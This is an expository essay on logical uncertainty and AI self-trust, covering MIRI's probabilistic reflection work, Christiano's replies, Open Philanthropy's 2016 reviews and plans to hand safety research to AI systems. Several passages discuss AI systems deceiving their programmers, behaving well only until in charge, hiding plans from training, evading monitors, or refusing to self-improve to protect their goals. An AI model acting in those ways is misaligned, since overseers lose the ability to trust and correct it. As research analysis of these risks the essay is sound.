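In 2013 Paul Christiano, a computer scientist then at the University of California, Berkeley, worked with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász on an approach that uses probabilities instead of proofs. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a loophole in Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that an expressive language can't contain a predicate that picks out its own true sentences. Such a predicate would let one write a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it were not true.

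The four researchers showed that a language can still contain a symbol for its own probability function, P. Under their rule, if P(φ) lies strictly between two numbers a and b, the system gives probability 1 to the statement that P(φ) lies between a and b.

A self-referential sentence shows how this avoids the paradox. Let W be "P gives this sentence a probability below 30%". If P(W) were below 30%, the rule would make the system certain that it was. That is equivalent to being certain of W, so P(W) would have to be 100%. If P(W) were above 30%, the system would be certain that W was false, so P(W) would have to be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(W) must be exactly 30%. The system can be certain that P(W) lies between 29.9% and 30.1%, or in any narrower range around 30%, but it can't be certain which side of 30% P(W) falls on. It assigns a 30% chance to P(W) being very slightly below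 30%.

The system thus knows its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly. MIRI presented this as a small sacrifice, since a reasoner has to treat most meaningful statements as uncertain anyway. The result gave researchers who worried about successors a reason to study logical uncertainty. The output of a successor's program is a mathematical fact that its parent can't calculate. If the parent can't prove that the successor is trustworthy, perhaps it can assign a well-founded probability to that claim, but someone would have to explain how a bounded reasoner should arrive at one.

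The 2013 work used a fixed-point theorem to show that a suitable P exists, but gave no way to calculate it. Yudkowsky cautioned that the obstacle would remain until someone had a computable version and could show a self-modifying agent using it. Logical induction, introduced three years later, was computable and included a form of trust in one's own future beliefs.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano doubted that any of this was especially important for safety. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on the wiki Arbital, he considers an agent A that shares our values and is as good as we are at estimating any empirical or mathematical quantity. A is deciding whether to create another agent, B. A can estimate how good the world would be with B in it, as it would any other quantity, without predictably overestimating or underestimating it. If B has the same goals, A will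 understand that B's existence tends to be good, without needing a special principle of self-trust.

On this view, approving a successor is a special case of making decisions under logical uncertainty. Christiano agrees that this raises open philosophical questions, but expects people to resolve them on the way to human-level AI, because an AI could hardly reason at a human level without handling such decisions. The AI itself could then do any remaining work on reliable successors, since it would be as good as a human engineer at assessing whether a system is reliable.

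Christiano argues that an AI would more realistically modify itself tens of times than billions, in answer to the objection that even a small risk per change becomes serious over billions of changes. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply efficiency by 1.3^10, or more than 13, and by then the AI is so much better at design that the earlier work is obsolete. If each change had a one in a thousand chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the total risk would be about 1% for ten changes and about 63% for a thousand. The AI loses little by saving up small improvements until they add up to 30%, since the old version still runs at 77% of the new one's speed.

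Christiano also thinks that the most worrying errors are rare. Most bugs become noticeable eventually. A bug that makes an AI hide its own faults has to leave the program working almost exactly as intended while subtly changing its goals. Earlier versions can monitor their successors, several different supervisory systems are unlikely to fail at once, and even a decision to deceive presumably results from a calculation that a monitor could observe.

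Another objection is that an AI might inherit a bad standard of reasoning. If its designers leave out a valid form of argument, it may treat that form as an error and build successors that reject it too. Christiano answers that an effective reasoner will adopt whatever patterns of reasoning lead to correct predictions, just as it adopts laws of physics. Humans argued about the rules of logic and developed them to fit the facts, and natural selection produced human brains without using logic.

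Humans also have no axiom that their own beliefs are true. They trust themselves as far as experience has shown that they are reliable. Christiano thinks an agent should treat its own judgement like that of a wise colleague, as evidence that other evidence can outweigh. Suppose the agent learns that it gives 49% to the sentence "I assign this sentence a probability below 50%". It can see that the sentence is true of that estimate, and revise it. This leaves open how a reasoner learns that a source is trustworthy, but Christiano doubts that techniques for formally licensing successors will help unless they also improve an agent's predictions.

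This argument is a strong reply to the claim that Löb's theorem would stop a sensible AI from improving itself, but a weaker reply to the whole safety problem, because it assumes an AI that already has the right values and good judgement. Good judgement must include some subtle corrections. For example, an agent that compares thousands of possible successors and picks the one with the highest estimated value will tend to pick one it has overestimated, unless it allows for this. A careful human statistician would allow for it, so Christiano's agent presumably would too, but its designers would need some reason to think so.

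Delegating the work raises a related problem. Soares and Fallenstein had already argued in their agenda that some research can't safely be left to machines. An automated engineer could improve computer vision even if its own vision started out poor, but nobody can safely give any AI problem to a highly intelligent system that has an incentive to deceive its programmers. They also thought that people need to understand a task before handing it over. Someone who knows probability theory can ask a machine for better approximations to Bayesian inference. Without the theory, they could only ask for good ways to revise their confidence in claims, and it would be much harder to know whether the machine had answered the right question.

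Soares and Fallenstein accepted that early smarter-than-human systems could do part of the work, if people could trust the research those systems produced. So they disagree with Christiano mainly about how much people need to understand before handing that work over.

### Heuristics and finite self-trust

Two of the reviewers Open Philanthropy consulted in 2016 made similar objections when assessing a MIRI paper on HOL, a family of computer systems for checking proofs. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers called the paper the first demonstration of an arbitrarily deep tower of reflection in a general-purpose proof checker. In such a tower, a program can check proofs about a program that checks proofs about another program, and so on, to a depth that depends on how large an infinite number one assumes to exist.

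One reviewer agreed with Christiano and thought that probabilistic reasoners who judged their own reliability as humans do would probably never encounter the obstacle. Soares agreed with most of this. He said that humans more or less manage to trust themselves, and that MIRI wanted to turn that observation into a theory. He also thought that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. Researchers used logic because it could already express claims such as "this program outputs 7" precisely, and they would gladly switch to better tools. Soares thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to align a very capable system without a principled understanding of its reasoning. He was also more hopeful that basic research could influence what kind of system came first.

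The other reviewer expected AI systems to be heuristic reasoners, which use logic where it is useful but don't rely on proofs. Soares replied that heuristics probably won't work well if they approximate a method that wouldn't work. The self-referential constructions behind Gödel's theorem also apply beyond logic, as the sentence W shows for probabilities. So anyone designing heuristics that can reason about themselves should find out which kinds of self-reference are reliable.

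But MIRI's own 2013 result is a counterexample to the general claim about approximations. Although the exact self-knowledge the four researchers wanted is impossible, a system can have self-knowledge that is accurate to any desired precision. Soares's remaining point is that one can't tell in advance which approximations will behave well. That is a good reason to study the question, though a developer might also find out by building and testing systems.

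A third reviewer suggested that it would be easier to add enough reflection axioms for any finite number of generations. If Christiano is right that tens of changes are enough, T1000 would be more than sufficient. Soares accepted that this helps in a sense, but MIRI didn't plan to run agents that reason purely in arithmetic, so it had no use for many extra levels of self-trust. It was asking how to design an aligned AI even with a computer the size of Jupiter, and had noticed that the best available models of abstract reasoning broke down when applied to themselves. The chain of weakening systems was a symptom of this problem, and fixing it separately would not explain the cause. The reviewer also proposed a modular agent that could improve some components as long as they kept certain weak properties, but MIRI had tried a modular approach and found that it didn't help.

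Soares mentions Andrew Critch's work on the prisoner's dilemma as an example of what such research can produce. Suppose each of two programs cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Both then cooperate, although one might expect each to wait forever for the other. Let C be the statement that both cooperate. If C has a proof, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, and so both do. That argument proves □C → C, and Löb's theorem then provides a proof of C. This works even if the programs' code is quite different. A program that will defect can't exploit them, because a reliable proof system contains no proof that the defector will cooperate. Critch showed that a version of this works for programs with limited time and memory.

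This answers part of the earlier puzzle about which opponents count as copies of oneself. It doesn't show that an AI needs a theory of self-trust to be safe, and Soares doesn't claim that it does.

### Trust without proofs

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) continued the attempt to replace proofs with probabilities. It defines an agent at one moment as trusting an agent at another if the first would not prefer to modify the second, given the chance. The definition covers an AI and its later self, as well as humans deciding whether to rely on an AI. It also covers an AI whose operators want to shut it down, in which case the AI should be content to let them decide.

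They prove several results about updateless agents, the simplest of which concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, rewriting oneself to do something is worth exactly as much as doing it without the rewrite, so no policy that includes self-modification can be better than the best policy without it. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has already chosen every future action has no later decisions to trust.

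An agent that chooses each action separately is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or green button twice, and it forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability g to its other press being green, then pressing green has an expected value of 10g dollars and pressing red has an expected value of 5(1 − g) dollars. When g is below 1/3, it presses red. It may do so both times and get $5 instead of $10, which would give it a reason to rewrite itself.

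One theorem assumes that these coordination problems don't arise and that each self-modification changes only one later choice. The agent compares forcing a particular later action with leaving its later self free to choose. It doesn't know what its later self will choose, but it knows that its later self will apply the same decision rule. Forcing an action can't be worth more than the best available action, and the agent expects its later self to do at least that well. It therefore never strictly prefers to interfere, though it might still do so if it is indifferent.

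Demski and colleagues point out a serious weakness in this argument. It requires the agent to estimate the value of the best later action as accurately as if it already knew which action that was. This is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. A bounded agent usually can't do that, so a realistic theorem would need an account of logical uncertainty, which Demski and colleagues prefer to call computational uncertainty.

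Demski and colleagues would start from logical induction, but its early probabilities can be almost arbitrary, and an updateless agent that relied on them could commit itself to a foolish policy. They want an agent that acts as if it had learned from its thinking whenever that is to its advantage. They illustrate this with a variant of counterfactual mugging in which the predictor's coin has an unknown bias. An agent that is willing to pay loses $10 on heads and gains $100 on tails. Before the toss that counts, the agent sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads, and pay if it is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of which ones it saw. Demski and colleagues don't yet know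 how to get this behaviour when the new information comes from calculation. They conjecture that further conditions on the agent's beliefs would be enough for a more realistic theorem, though even that would be "woefully unrealistic".

### Handing research to AI systems

By late 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, including some of the work of building their own successors. The people in charge can't check all of it. The safety researcher Joshua Clymer, who in 2025 set out a plan for handing safety work to AI, imagines agents that complete 10,000 four-hour tasks a day. One person would need about 20 years to do each day's work, so anyone who still had to approve the results would be approving them without really reviewing them.

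Clymer thinks human researchers should aim to replace themselves safely with AI systems rather than work out how to align superintelligence directly. These systems must be at least as good at safety research as the best human experts, and people must have reason to trust them. The AI systems would then build somewhat more capable successors, check them, and hand the work over to them. Clymer suggests several grounds for trust, including tests of behaviour, arrangements in which AI systems watch one another, and samples of the work they did while humans could still supervise it. None of this involves proving that the successor is safe, which is also true of what Christiano had in mind.

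Yudkowsky objected that if people can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones, training an AI on their approval will produce arguments that win approval. Clymer replied that the AI could learn how people improve their views over time, instead of repeating their present ones. Another critic asked what developers would do if they caught a system planning to behave well only until it was in charge, since training it to stop might only teach it to hide the plan better. Clymer agreed that preventing this is the main problem humans have to solve, and thinks researchers can make progress on it through experiments.

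A good track record is weak evidence about a system that knows it is building a track record. Developers have all of a trained network's weights, so they could in principle calculate what it will do with a given input, but they can't do this for every situation it may face. Deciding whether to trust it is therefore partly a matter of logical uncertainty. Clymer's critics worry that people will approve a bad successor. Löb's theorem plays no role in that problem, unlike the one Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described, in which an agent can't approve a good successor.

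Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a capable AI would face the same danger from its successor as humans face from AI. For example, suppose people train a system to make paperclips, but it comes to value bending metal because bending earned it rewards. It then uses the same rewards to train a more capable system, which discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient. The new system is better at making paperclips, but to the old one it is a rival that uses up metal for the wrong purpose. The old system can't simply copy its goals into the new one, because they are spread over billions of parameters that it can't interpret.

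Salib argues that the outcome depends on the order in which an AI becomes able to recognise this danger, improve itself and align a successor. An AI that recognises the danger before it can align a successor has a reason to stop until it has solved alignment, while one that can align successors first never has to pause. Salib considers recognising the danger the easiest of these abilities and alignment the hardest, and therefore predicts that progress will plateau for a time around human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

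Progress had not levelled off by December 2026, and AI systems were helping to build their successors. This counts against the prediction, but only weakly against the reasoning behind it, because developers decide what their systems work on and current systems may have no settled goals to protect. Salib's argument also qualifies Christiano's reply. A well-calibrated AI with good values would approve a successor that shared them, but it would have a reason to wait if it couldn't tell what values the successor had learned in training.

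## The general case for a theory, from 2014

Copies and successors are special situations, and an AI might rarely meet either. Soares and Fallenstein also made a more general argument in their 2014 agenda, which applies to any smarter-than-human system that has to think before it acts. Its steps are roughly these:

1. A smarter-than-human system will do almost all of its reasoning under logical uncertainty.
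2. Mistakes in that reasoning could be catastrophic, so people need good grounds for confidence before they rely on it.
3. Passing tests does not provide such grounds. People also need to know exactly what problem the system has to solve, and why this particular system should solve it.
4. Nobody can yet state the problem of reasoning well under logical uncertainty, because standard probability theory, game theory and Bayesian networks (diagrams of how uncertain facts depend on one another) all assume logical omniscience.
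5. People can't safely hand the problem to an AI before they can state it, and ordinary AI research may never state it for them.
6. People should therefore develop a theory of logical uncertainty before anyone builds such a system.

*Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, which the same two researchers published in 2015, comes to a similar conclusion. According to MIRI's announcement, developing the tools to build "highly reliable artificial reasoners" requires a better theory.

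Few people would dispute that logical uncertainty is very common. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) gives the example of an agent that must choose between quicksort and mergesort to sort a dataset. Quicksort is usually faster, but not on every dataset. The agent could run both to find out which is faster, but by then it would have sorted the data twice. Programmers routinely make this choice by rule of thumb, though, and a bad guess usually does little harm.

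The argument that testing is not enough starts from an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002. They used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to produce an oscillator. The resulting circuit used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Anyone who tested it only in that room would have thought it worked. Soares and Fallenstein expect a superintelligent system to find much stranger solutions, in situations its programmers never imagined.

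They accept that nobody can explain why a practical system works before it exists, but they think researchers can already work on stating the problem. They also doubt that others will do this work. Causal decision theory, for instance, may be good enough for building a smarter-than-human system even though it recommends defecting against an exact copy, so developers might have no reason to replace it. They concede that a theory of logical uncertainty could make any intelligent system easier to build, including an unsafe one. They think it would help most with safe systems, but they give no evidence beyond the argument itself.

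### Poe, Shannon and the game tree

Soares and Fallenstein use the history of chess to explain what it means to state a problem. In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe compared the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. In a calculation, each step follows necessarily from the one before, so gears can carry it out. In chess, no particular move follows from the position, and the opponent's reply is uncertain. Poe concluded that no mere machine could play chess. The Turk did have a person hidden inside, but his argument was wrong.

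In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play chess perfectly. It would list every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on until every line of play ended in a win, a loss or a draw. Then it would work backwards to choose its move. Suppose it can play move A or move B. After A, the opponent can choose between a line the machine wins and one it loses, so A counts as a loss. After B, every reply leads to a draw, so the machine should play B.

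No computer can build the whole tree, which Shannon estimated to have around 10^120 lines. Practical programs look some way ahead and estimate how good the resulting positions are. Each estimate is a guess at the result of perfect play, which the full tree defines. Soares and Fallenstein think it would be hard to justify confidence in a chess heuristic without the idea of the full tree, and they want to give general intelligence the same kind of foundation.

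The analogy makes a good case that people can state a problem exactly long before they can solve it, and that clever people go wrong without such a statement. It is weaker support for a theory of logical uncertainty in particular. The rules of chess already determine the result of perfect play from any position, so every chess program that estimates this result is reasoning under logical uncertainty. Programmers had no theory of how to make such estimates, yet they built programs that beat every human player. They knew about the game tree, but learned which estimates were good largely by playing games. Someone who had never heard of the tree could still be confident in a program that had beaten grandmasters a thousand times.

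Chess also has fixed rules and a clear result, and losing a game does no harm. Nobody knows whether acting well in the world has an ideal solution that can be described in a paragraph.

### Making a hard-to-compute function large

In the 2016 comments on Open Philanthropy's reviews, Soares stated the general argument more mathematically. Let f be a function that takes an AI's next action, encoded as a number, and returns how good the universe will be if the AI takes it. The whole AI problem is then to find an input that makes f large. Decision theory is needed to specify the right f, because it determines what "if the AI takes this action" means. A theory of logical uncertainty is needed to explain how to search for a good input when f is too hard to compute.

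A small example uses a well-known rule for whole numbers, which halves an even number, triples an odd number and adds 1, and stops on reaching 1. The number of steps from q is f(q). Starting at 6, the sequence is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, so f(6) = 8. An agent must choose a number from 1 to 30 and will earn a dollar for each step from that number, but it only has time to trace the numbers up to 26. The best of these is 25, which takes 23 steps.

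The agent can settle three of the remaining four numbers with little work. It halves 28 to get 14, which it knows takes 17 steps, so f(28) = 18. It finds in a similar way that 29 and 30 also take 18 steps. But 27 leads to 82 and then 41, which it hasn't traced. The 26 numbers it has traced take 10.6 steps on average. If it treats 27 like the others, the chance that 27 takes more steps than any of them is about 1 in 27. Choosing 27 is then worth more than $23 only if the agent expects a new record to be above 345 steps. It chooses 25 and earns $23, although 27 actually takes 111 steps.

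The agent knew exactly how f was defined and made no arithmetic mistakes. Its choice depended on which numbers it counted as similar to 27, and on whether it should have paid attention to the climb to 41, which was higher than any number it had traced. A theory of logical uncertainty would have to include rules for using such clues. Even an agent following a good theory might have chosen 25, because a sensible bet can lose.

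Real decisions also depend on facts about the world. Soares includes these by treating physical uncertainty as a combination of uncertainty about what the laws of physics imply and uncertainty about where in the universe one is. This makes the formulation very general, but it leaves a large part of alignment to the choice of f. Somebody has to decide what counts as a good universe, and an AI that was excellent at making the wrong function large would be dangerous. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda treats the choice of goals as a separate problem.

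### The reviewers' objections

Open Philanthropy commissioned its 2016 reviews to help decide on a grant to MIRI. It considered five papers or results, four of them about logical uncertainty. Its technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. It also hired eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student. Its *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews, some of the paper on proof checkers and reflection and the rest of two papers that each address half of the problem of logical uncertainty.

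*Inductive Coherence* is about logical relations between claims. For example, a predictor might assign probabilities to the claims that a program outputs an odd number and that it outputs an even number, for each program in a long series. If the predictor is inductively coherent, the two probabilities for each program eventually add up to no more than 1, even before it has proved that the two claims exclude each other.

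*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* describes a predictor that learns frequencies from the results of short computations and uses them to forecast the results of long ones. This is difficult because results can arrive late and can depend on one another. If a single coin toss determines a thousand results and lands heads, a forecaster that always predicts heads gets a thousand successes from one lucky guess. A standard method that favours forecasters with good records will then rely on it for the next batch, which depends on a new toss. The paper's algorithm therefore scores forecasters on widely spaced predictions that are independent of each other.

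Most of the reviewers were unimpressed by these two papers, and Soares agreed that neither was compelling alone. Soares cared that the simple method for one task did not fit with the simple method for the other, because a good reasoner needs to do both. Asked for a natural case where the first paper's method did better than older ones, Soares named Peano arithmetic. Its principle of induction is an infinite list of axioms, one for each property. If a predictor gives each axiom an independent probability of 1/2, the chance that the first n are all true is 1/2^n, which shrinks to 0. The predictor then can't suppose that arithmetic is true and reason from there. The older methods have this problem, which the first paper's method avoids.

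One adviser's main objection to *Inductive Coherence* was that its guarantee covers only what a predictor does in the limit, whereas a real system has to act after a finite time. An outside reviewer correctly suspected that no algorithm can tell in general how close an early estimate is to its final value. The final value is 1 for statements that Peano arithmetic proves and 0 for those it refutes, so such an algorithm could separate the two groups, which no program can do for every statement. Soares doesn't answer this point in his comments.

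The adviser preferred research like double Q-learning. Q-learning trains a system by having it estimate the value of each action, and those estimates tend to be too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. At least one estimate is too high three times out of four, so the larger of the two averages 0.5. Double Q-learning corrects this by using one set of estimates to pick the action and another to judge it. The problem concerns a real system at a particular moment, and the solution also improved performance.

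Soares agreed that this was a good kind of research but expected the machine learning community to do it without MIRI's help. As with reflection, Soares thought the deeper disagreement was about whether basic research could and should change how people build AI, perhaps as much as the move from expert systems to deep learning did. This is a reasonable way to divide up the work, but the reply gives no reason to think that results about the limit will bring about such a change.

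The adviser also argued that *Inductive Coherence* aimed at perfect reasoning, which differs from safe reasoning. A system that misses a whole class of patterns could still be safe if it is well calibrated, while an inductively coherent system could be certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as it would correct itself with more computation. Soares accepted that pursuing perfection can get in the way of a good solution, and described the work as using simple models to fill basic gaps in our understanding of good reasoning.

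Soares could have given a stronger answer, because calibration does not guarantee safety either. Suppose a system considers 1,000 plans and gives each a 99% chance of being safe. If 990 of them are safe, the system is well calibrated. But if the ten unsafe plans have the highest expected profits because they cut corners, a system that picks the plan with the highest expected profit will pick an unsafe one. A system that searches for extreme values needs to be right about the options it selects, which is harder than being right on average. The adviser's criticism of inductive coherence still stands, though, because inductive coherence doesn't ensure that the system is right about those options.

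Reviewers also complained about speed. The algorithm in *Inductive Coherence* takes doubly exponential time. If that meant 2^(2^n) steps on a computer that performs a billion steps a second, n = 5 would take four seconds and n = 6 would take 585 years. One outside reviewer found it almost self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power when the question arises from a lack of it. Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. He said the existing ideal methods of prediction were uncomputable and still couldn't handle mathematical conjectures, so a doubly exponential algorithm was progress mainly because it was computable. That is a fair defence of the papers as mathematics, but they need much more work before they can justify confidence in a real system.

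Another adviser doubted that logical uncertainty was especially important for safety, but thought that systems we understand better in theory are probably safer, and that this was a fairly good reason to work on logical uncertainty. Soares said this was close to the main reason for doing the research. But the adviser thought MIRI was trying very hard to find the right class of models for an AI to use, and would instead assume that people will get something wrong and make systems robust to those mistakes.

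Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, less confidently, that its agenda had little potential compared with other safety research. It gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year it had considered. Its advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the most capable AI systems are built with deep learning. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, was the most optimistic. In 2017, after a respected machine learning researcher praised logical induction, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, though it remained sceptical on balance.

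### Removing confusion

In *Comment on decision theory* (2018), Rob Bensinger explained on MIRI's behalf that its researchers were studying counterfactuals and similar puzzles because these exposed gaps in our understanding of good reasoning. Contrary to what some critics thought, they were not trying to design an AI that would follow a particular decision theory or reason by explicit logic. Humans evolved without anyone understanding probability theory, so trial and error might also produce a capable AI. But its developers would be "flying blind", unable to tell beforehand which kinds of design were promising, predict how safe a proposed system would be, or find the root cause of a fault.

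This makes the proposal easier to defend, because a theory could be useful even if no AI ever ran it, just as probability theory helps people analyse programs that don't explicitly calculate probabilities. It also makes success harder to judge, because researchers can check whether an algorithm works, but they may feel less confused without being any better at predicting what a trained network will do.

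Bensinger compares the work to discovering the law of gravity before designing a rocket. In a reply to the post, Alignment Forum commenter gsastry suggested that MIRI might be thinking of an ideal reasoner as something like a Carnot engine, the theoretical heat engine that no real engine can outperform.

### Where practice came before theory

The history of steam engines is evidence against the claim that justified confidence in a system requires a theory of it. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the theory of the ideal engine in 1824. In the century between, mine owners had good reason to expect their engines to keep pumping water, because they had watched similar engines do so for years. Doctors likewise vaccinated people against smallpox for decades before anyone established the germ theory of disease.

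Experience was a good guide in those cases because future use resembled past use and people could learn from failures. Boilers exploded and killed people, but engineers could learn from the explosions and build better ones. Engines also didn't behave differently when an inspector was watching. Soares and Fallenstein think none of these conditions will hold for smarter-than-human AI. It may act in situations unlike any test, a single failure could be catastrophic, and it may have an incentive to deceive the people testing it. If they are right, a good record is not enough. The argument depends on these claims about AI, so people who expect to notice and correct mistakes along the way can reject it without denying that theory is valuable.

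The engines also show that a theory of the ideal case may be the wrong theory for safety. Carnot's result limits the fraction of its heat that an engine can turn into work to 1 − C/H, where H and C are the absolute temperatures of its hot and cold parts. With a boiler at 450 kelvin and a condenser at 300 kelvin, the limit is one third. The formula doesn't give the pressure at which the boiler will burst. To prevent explosions, engineers needed safety valves, regular inspections and knowledge of the strength of iron plates.

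The first nuclear reactor is a better precedent for MIRI. Enrico Fermi's team built it in 1942 in Chicago, where they could not risk learning by accident how a chain reaction gets out of control. They had a theory of how neutrons multiply, and they took measurements as they added each layer, so they could predict when the reaction would sustain itself. Their theory covered the dangerous event itself, and they could check it against the reactor while it was still safe. Neither of the two papers on logical uncertainty that Open Philanthropy's reviewers read in 2016 gave developers a comparable way to predict when an AI's reasoning would fail.

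## The reply that trained systems will learn it, from 2015

Developers who can't predict from theory when an AI's reasoning will fail might instead train it to reason well and observe how it performs. Christiano has defended this approach in detail and described where it could fail.

### Hand-coding against learning

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, asks how to build an AI that people could safely tell to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The AI must not run over people who stand in its way, choose a poisonous paint because it is cheaper, or paint everything else as well in case some of it counts as a car. Yudkowsky divides the work of building such an AI into research problems, such as measuring a plan's side effects and making the system stop once it has done the job well enough.

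In a comment on Arbital, Christiano proposed to turn almost all of these into learning problems. People would reject plans with huge side effects, and the AI would learn to avoid such plans. Experiments could then show which parts were hard. Vague philosophical issues would become precise technical ones, because each would correspond to a higher or lower reward in training. Future researchers will have better learning systems, so Christiano thought today's researchers should look for problems that learning can't solve and leave the rest for later.

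Christiano also argued that hand-coded methods have a poor record against learned ones. Even probabilistic reasoning now looked like something AI systems should learn for themselves. Machine learning researchers increasingly used probability to analyse their systems instead of building its rules into them. This is good evidence against writing a theory of logical uncertainty into an AI by hand, but weaker evidence against having a theory at all, because MIRI also wanted one for analysis, as Bensinger later explained.

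Yudkowsky replied on 16 March 2016 that people might be unable to test this disagreement before the critical stage. If simple learning systems behaved badly, Christiano could expect more predictive power to fix them. If they behaved well, Yudkowsky could object that the tests were too similar to the training. He also thought that relying on a system whose workings people didn't understand even in the abstract might be fatal, but he didn't object to trying both approaches at once. The same difficulty affects theories, since a theorem about an ideal reasoner may not apply to the system people build.

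### Statements too hard to check

Christiano didn't think existing learning methods were enough. In Arbital's *Learning and logic*, he considers a program f that is simple to define but would take far too long to run. It takes two inputs, x and y, and outputs 0 or 1. Given x, an AI has to find a y for which f outputs 1. If f ran quickly, developers could test each y the AI suggested and reward the ones that worked. Since they can't, the AI needs some other way to judge how likely f is to output 1. Christiano knew of no reasonable algorithm for this.

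He thinks the problem matters because people will eventually want to give AI tasks whose success they can't easily measure, and logic is one of the simplest languages for stating such tasks exactly. He also expects any good solution to make full use of what a system can already do. If a system can argue persuasively for a theorem when that earns it a reward, it should also be able to give the theorem a high probability.

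Programs that search for proofs by fixed rules don't meet this standard, partly because logic is often a poor way to store knowledge. Someone who learns the finishing order of 100 runners can remember one list instead of 4,950 facts about who beat whom. Christiano wants systems that learn such representations for themselves.

The obvious alternative is to train a network on statements that people can check. The network gives each statement a probability, and its score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. Suppose 70% of the statements of some kind are true, and the network can't tell which. Its average score will be −0.61 if it gives each of them a probability of 70%, −0.69 if it gives 50%, and −0.76 if it gives 90%. Training for a higher score therefore pushes the network towards calibration, without anyone programming a theory of it.

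But people can only train the network this way on statements simple enough to check, and then they have to trust it on harder ones. Patterns in easy cases can be misleading. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, so a network trained on those 40 cases could reasonably predict another prime at n = 40. But the formula then gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

Christiano thinks a network might generalise correctly when it learns a simple function such as multiplication. But judging all kinds of mathematical claims draws on many more abilities, and he would be "completely unsurprised" if many models that did well on easy statements behaved pathologically on very hard ones. Training the network on people's best guesses about hard statements would only teach it to predict those guesses.

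Computer-checked proofs reduce this problem. A computer can check a proof of even a very hard theorem, as with the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so developers can reward a system for finding one. That doesn't help with statements that nobody can prove or refute before a decision has to be made, where a good probability is most useful.

### A game between two learners

Christiano's own preliminary proposal can train a system on statements whose truth nobody knows. One learner, P, gives probabilities to statements. Another, A, earns a reward for finding inconsistencies among them. It can use four kinds of check:

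- For any statements φ and ψ, P(φ) should equal P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).
- If φ is a claim about every x, and φ′ is the same claim about one particular x, then P(φ and φ′) should equal P(φ).
- If φ and ψ are obviously equivalent, then P(φ) should equal P(ψ).
- If φ is an observed fact, then P(φ) should be 1.

Let φ be the claim that a certain program outputs an even number, and ψ the claim that its output is above 100. P gives φ a probability of 60%. Separate copies of P give 25% to "even and above 100" and 20% to "even and not above 100". These two should add up to 60%, but they add up to 45%, so A has found an inconsistency. P's penalty depends on how far its three answers are from the closest consistent set, which is roughly 54%, 30% and 24%.

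Answers can pass this check without being true, and P could also pass it by answering 0% all three times. But A can go through a calculation one step at a time and penalise P for any step that doesn't fit with the one before. To avoid every penalty, P has to get the final result right.

The same few checks can also enforce forms of reasoning that nobody wrote into the game. Suppose P is confident that a property holds for 0 and that it passes from every number to the next, but doubts that it holds for 1,000,000. A can ask about 500,000, then keep halving the range in which P's answer changes from yes to no. After about 20 questions, A finds two neighbouring numbers that P treats differently, which conflicts with P's belief that the property always passes to the next number. This puts P under pressure to respect induction. P could make each conflict smaller by lowering its confidence gradually,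 though Christiano thinks a cleverer strategy for A would limit this.

### Which inconsistencies matter

A learner that passed every possible check would be logically omniscient, so A will always find something wrong. The game only makes P consistent on the kinds of questions A tends to ask. If people want to know whether a control program will ever open a particular valve, A might keep earning rewards for finding inconsistencies about the digits of π. Christiano considers this the proposal's most important fault, and thinks the scheme is useless unless someone can fix this fault.

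One possible solution is to reward A more for exposing errors in statements that P considers correlated with the question people care about, but P may not have noticed the connection. In the earlier example of two tickets priced at 30 and 60 cents, only a long proof showed that the two statements were equivalent. If P treats them as unrelated, A gets no extra reward for exposing the conflict, even though this is the kind of error P most needs to correct.

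Christiano also suggests training a separate function to estimate relevance, or rewarding A for finding errors in simple statements. He admits there is no principled reason to expect the first to work. The second would require P to detect every argument made up of simple statements, whether or not it was relevant.

The game's referee is also very limited because it accepts only the four kinds of inconsistency. Mathematicians use many other clues, such as the fact that a pattern has held in similar cases. P and A can learn to use these clues when they guess, but A can't use them to prove that P has made a mistake. P might even be able to tell that a useful axiom is true and still have no incentive to give it a high probability.

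People could train a better referee on human judgements of what counts as inconsistent. A would then have an incentive to manipulate or deceive the people making those judgements. Christiano thinks this might be manageable if developers started with weak learners and used them to build stronger ones. The referee would also have to weigh partial inconsistencies against one another, which he expects to be difficult.

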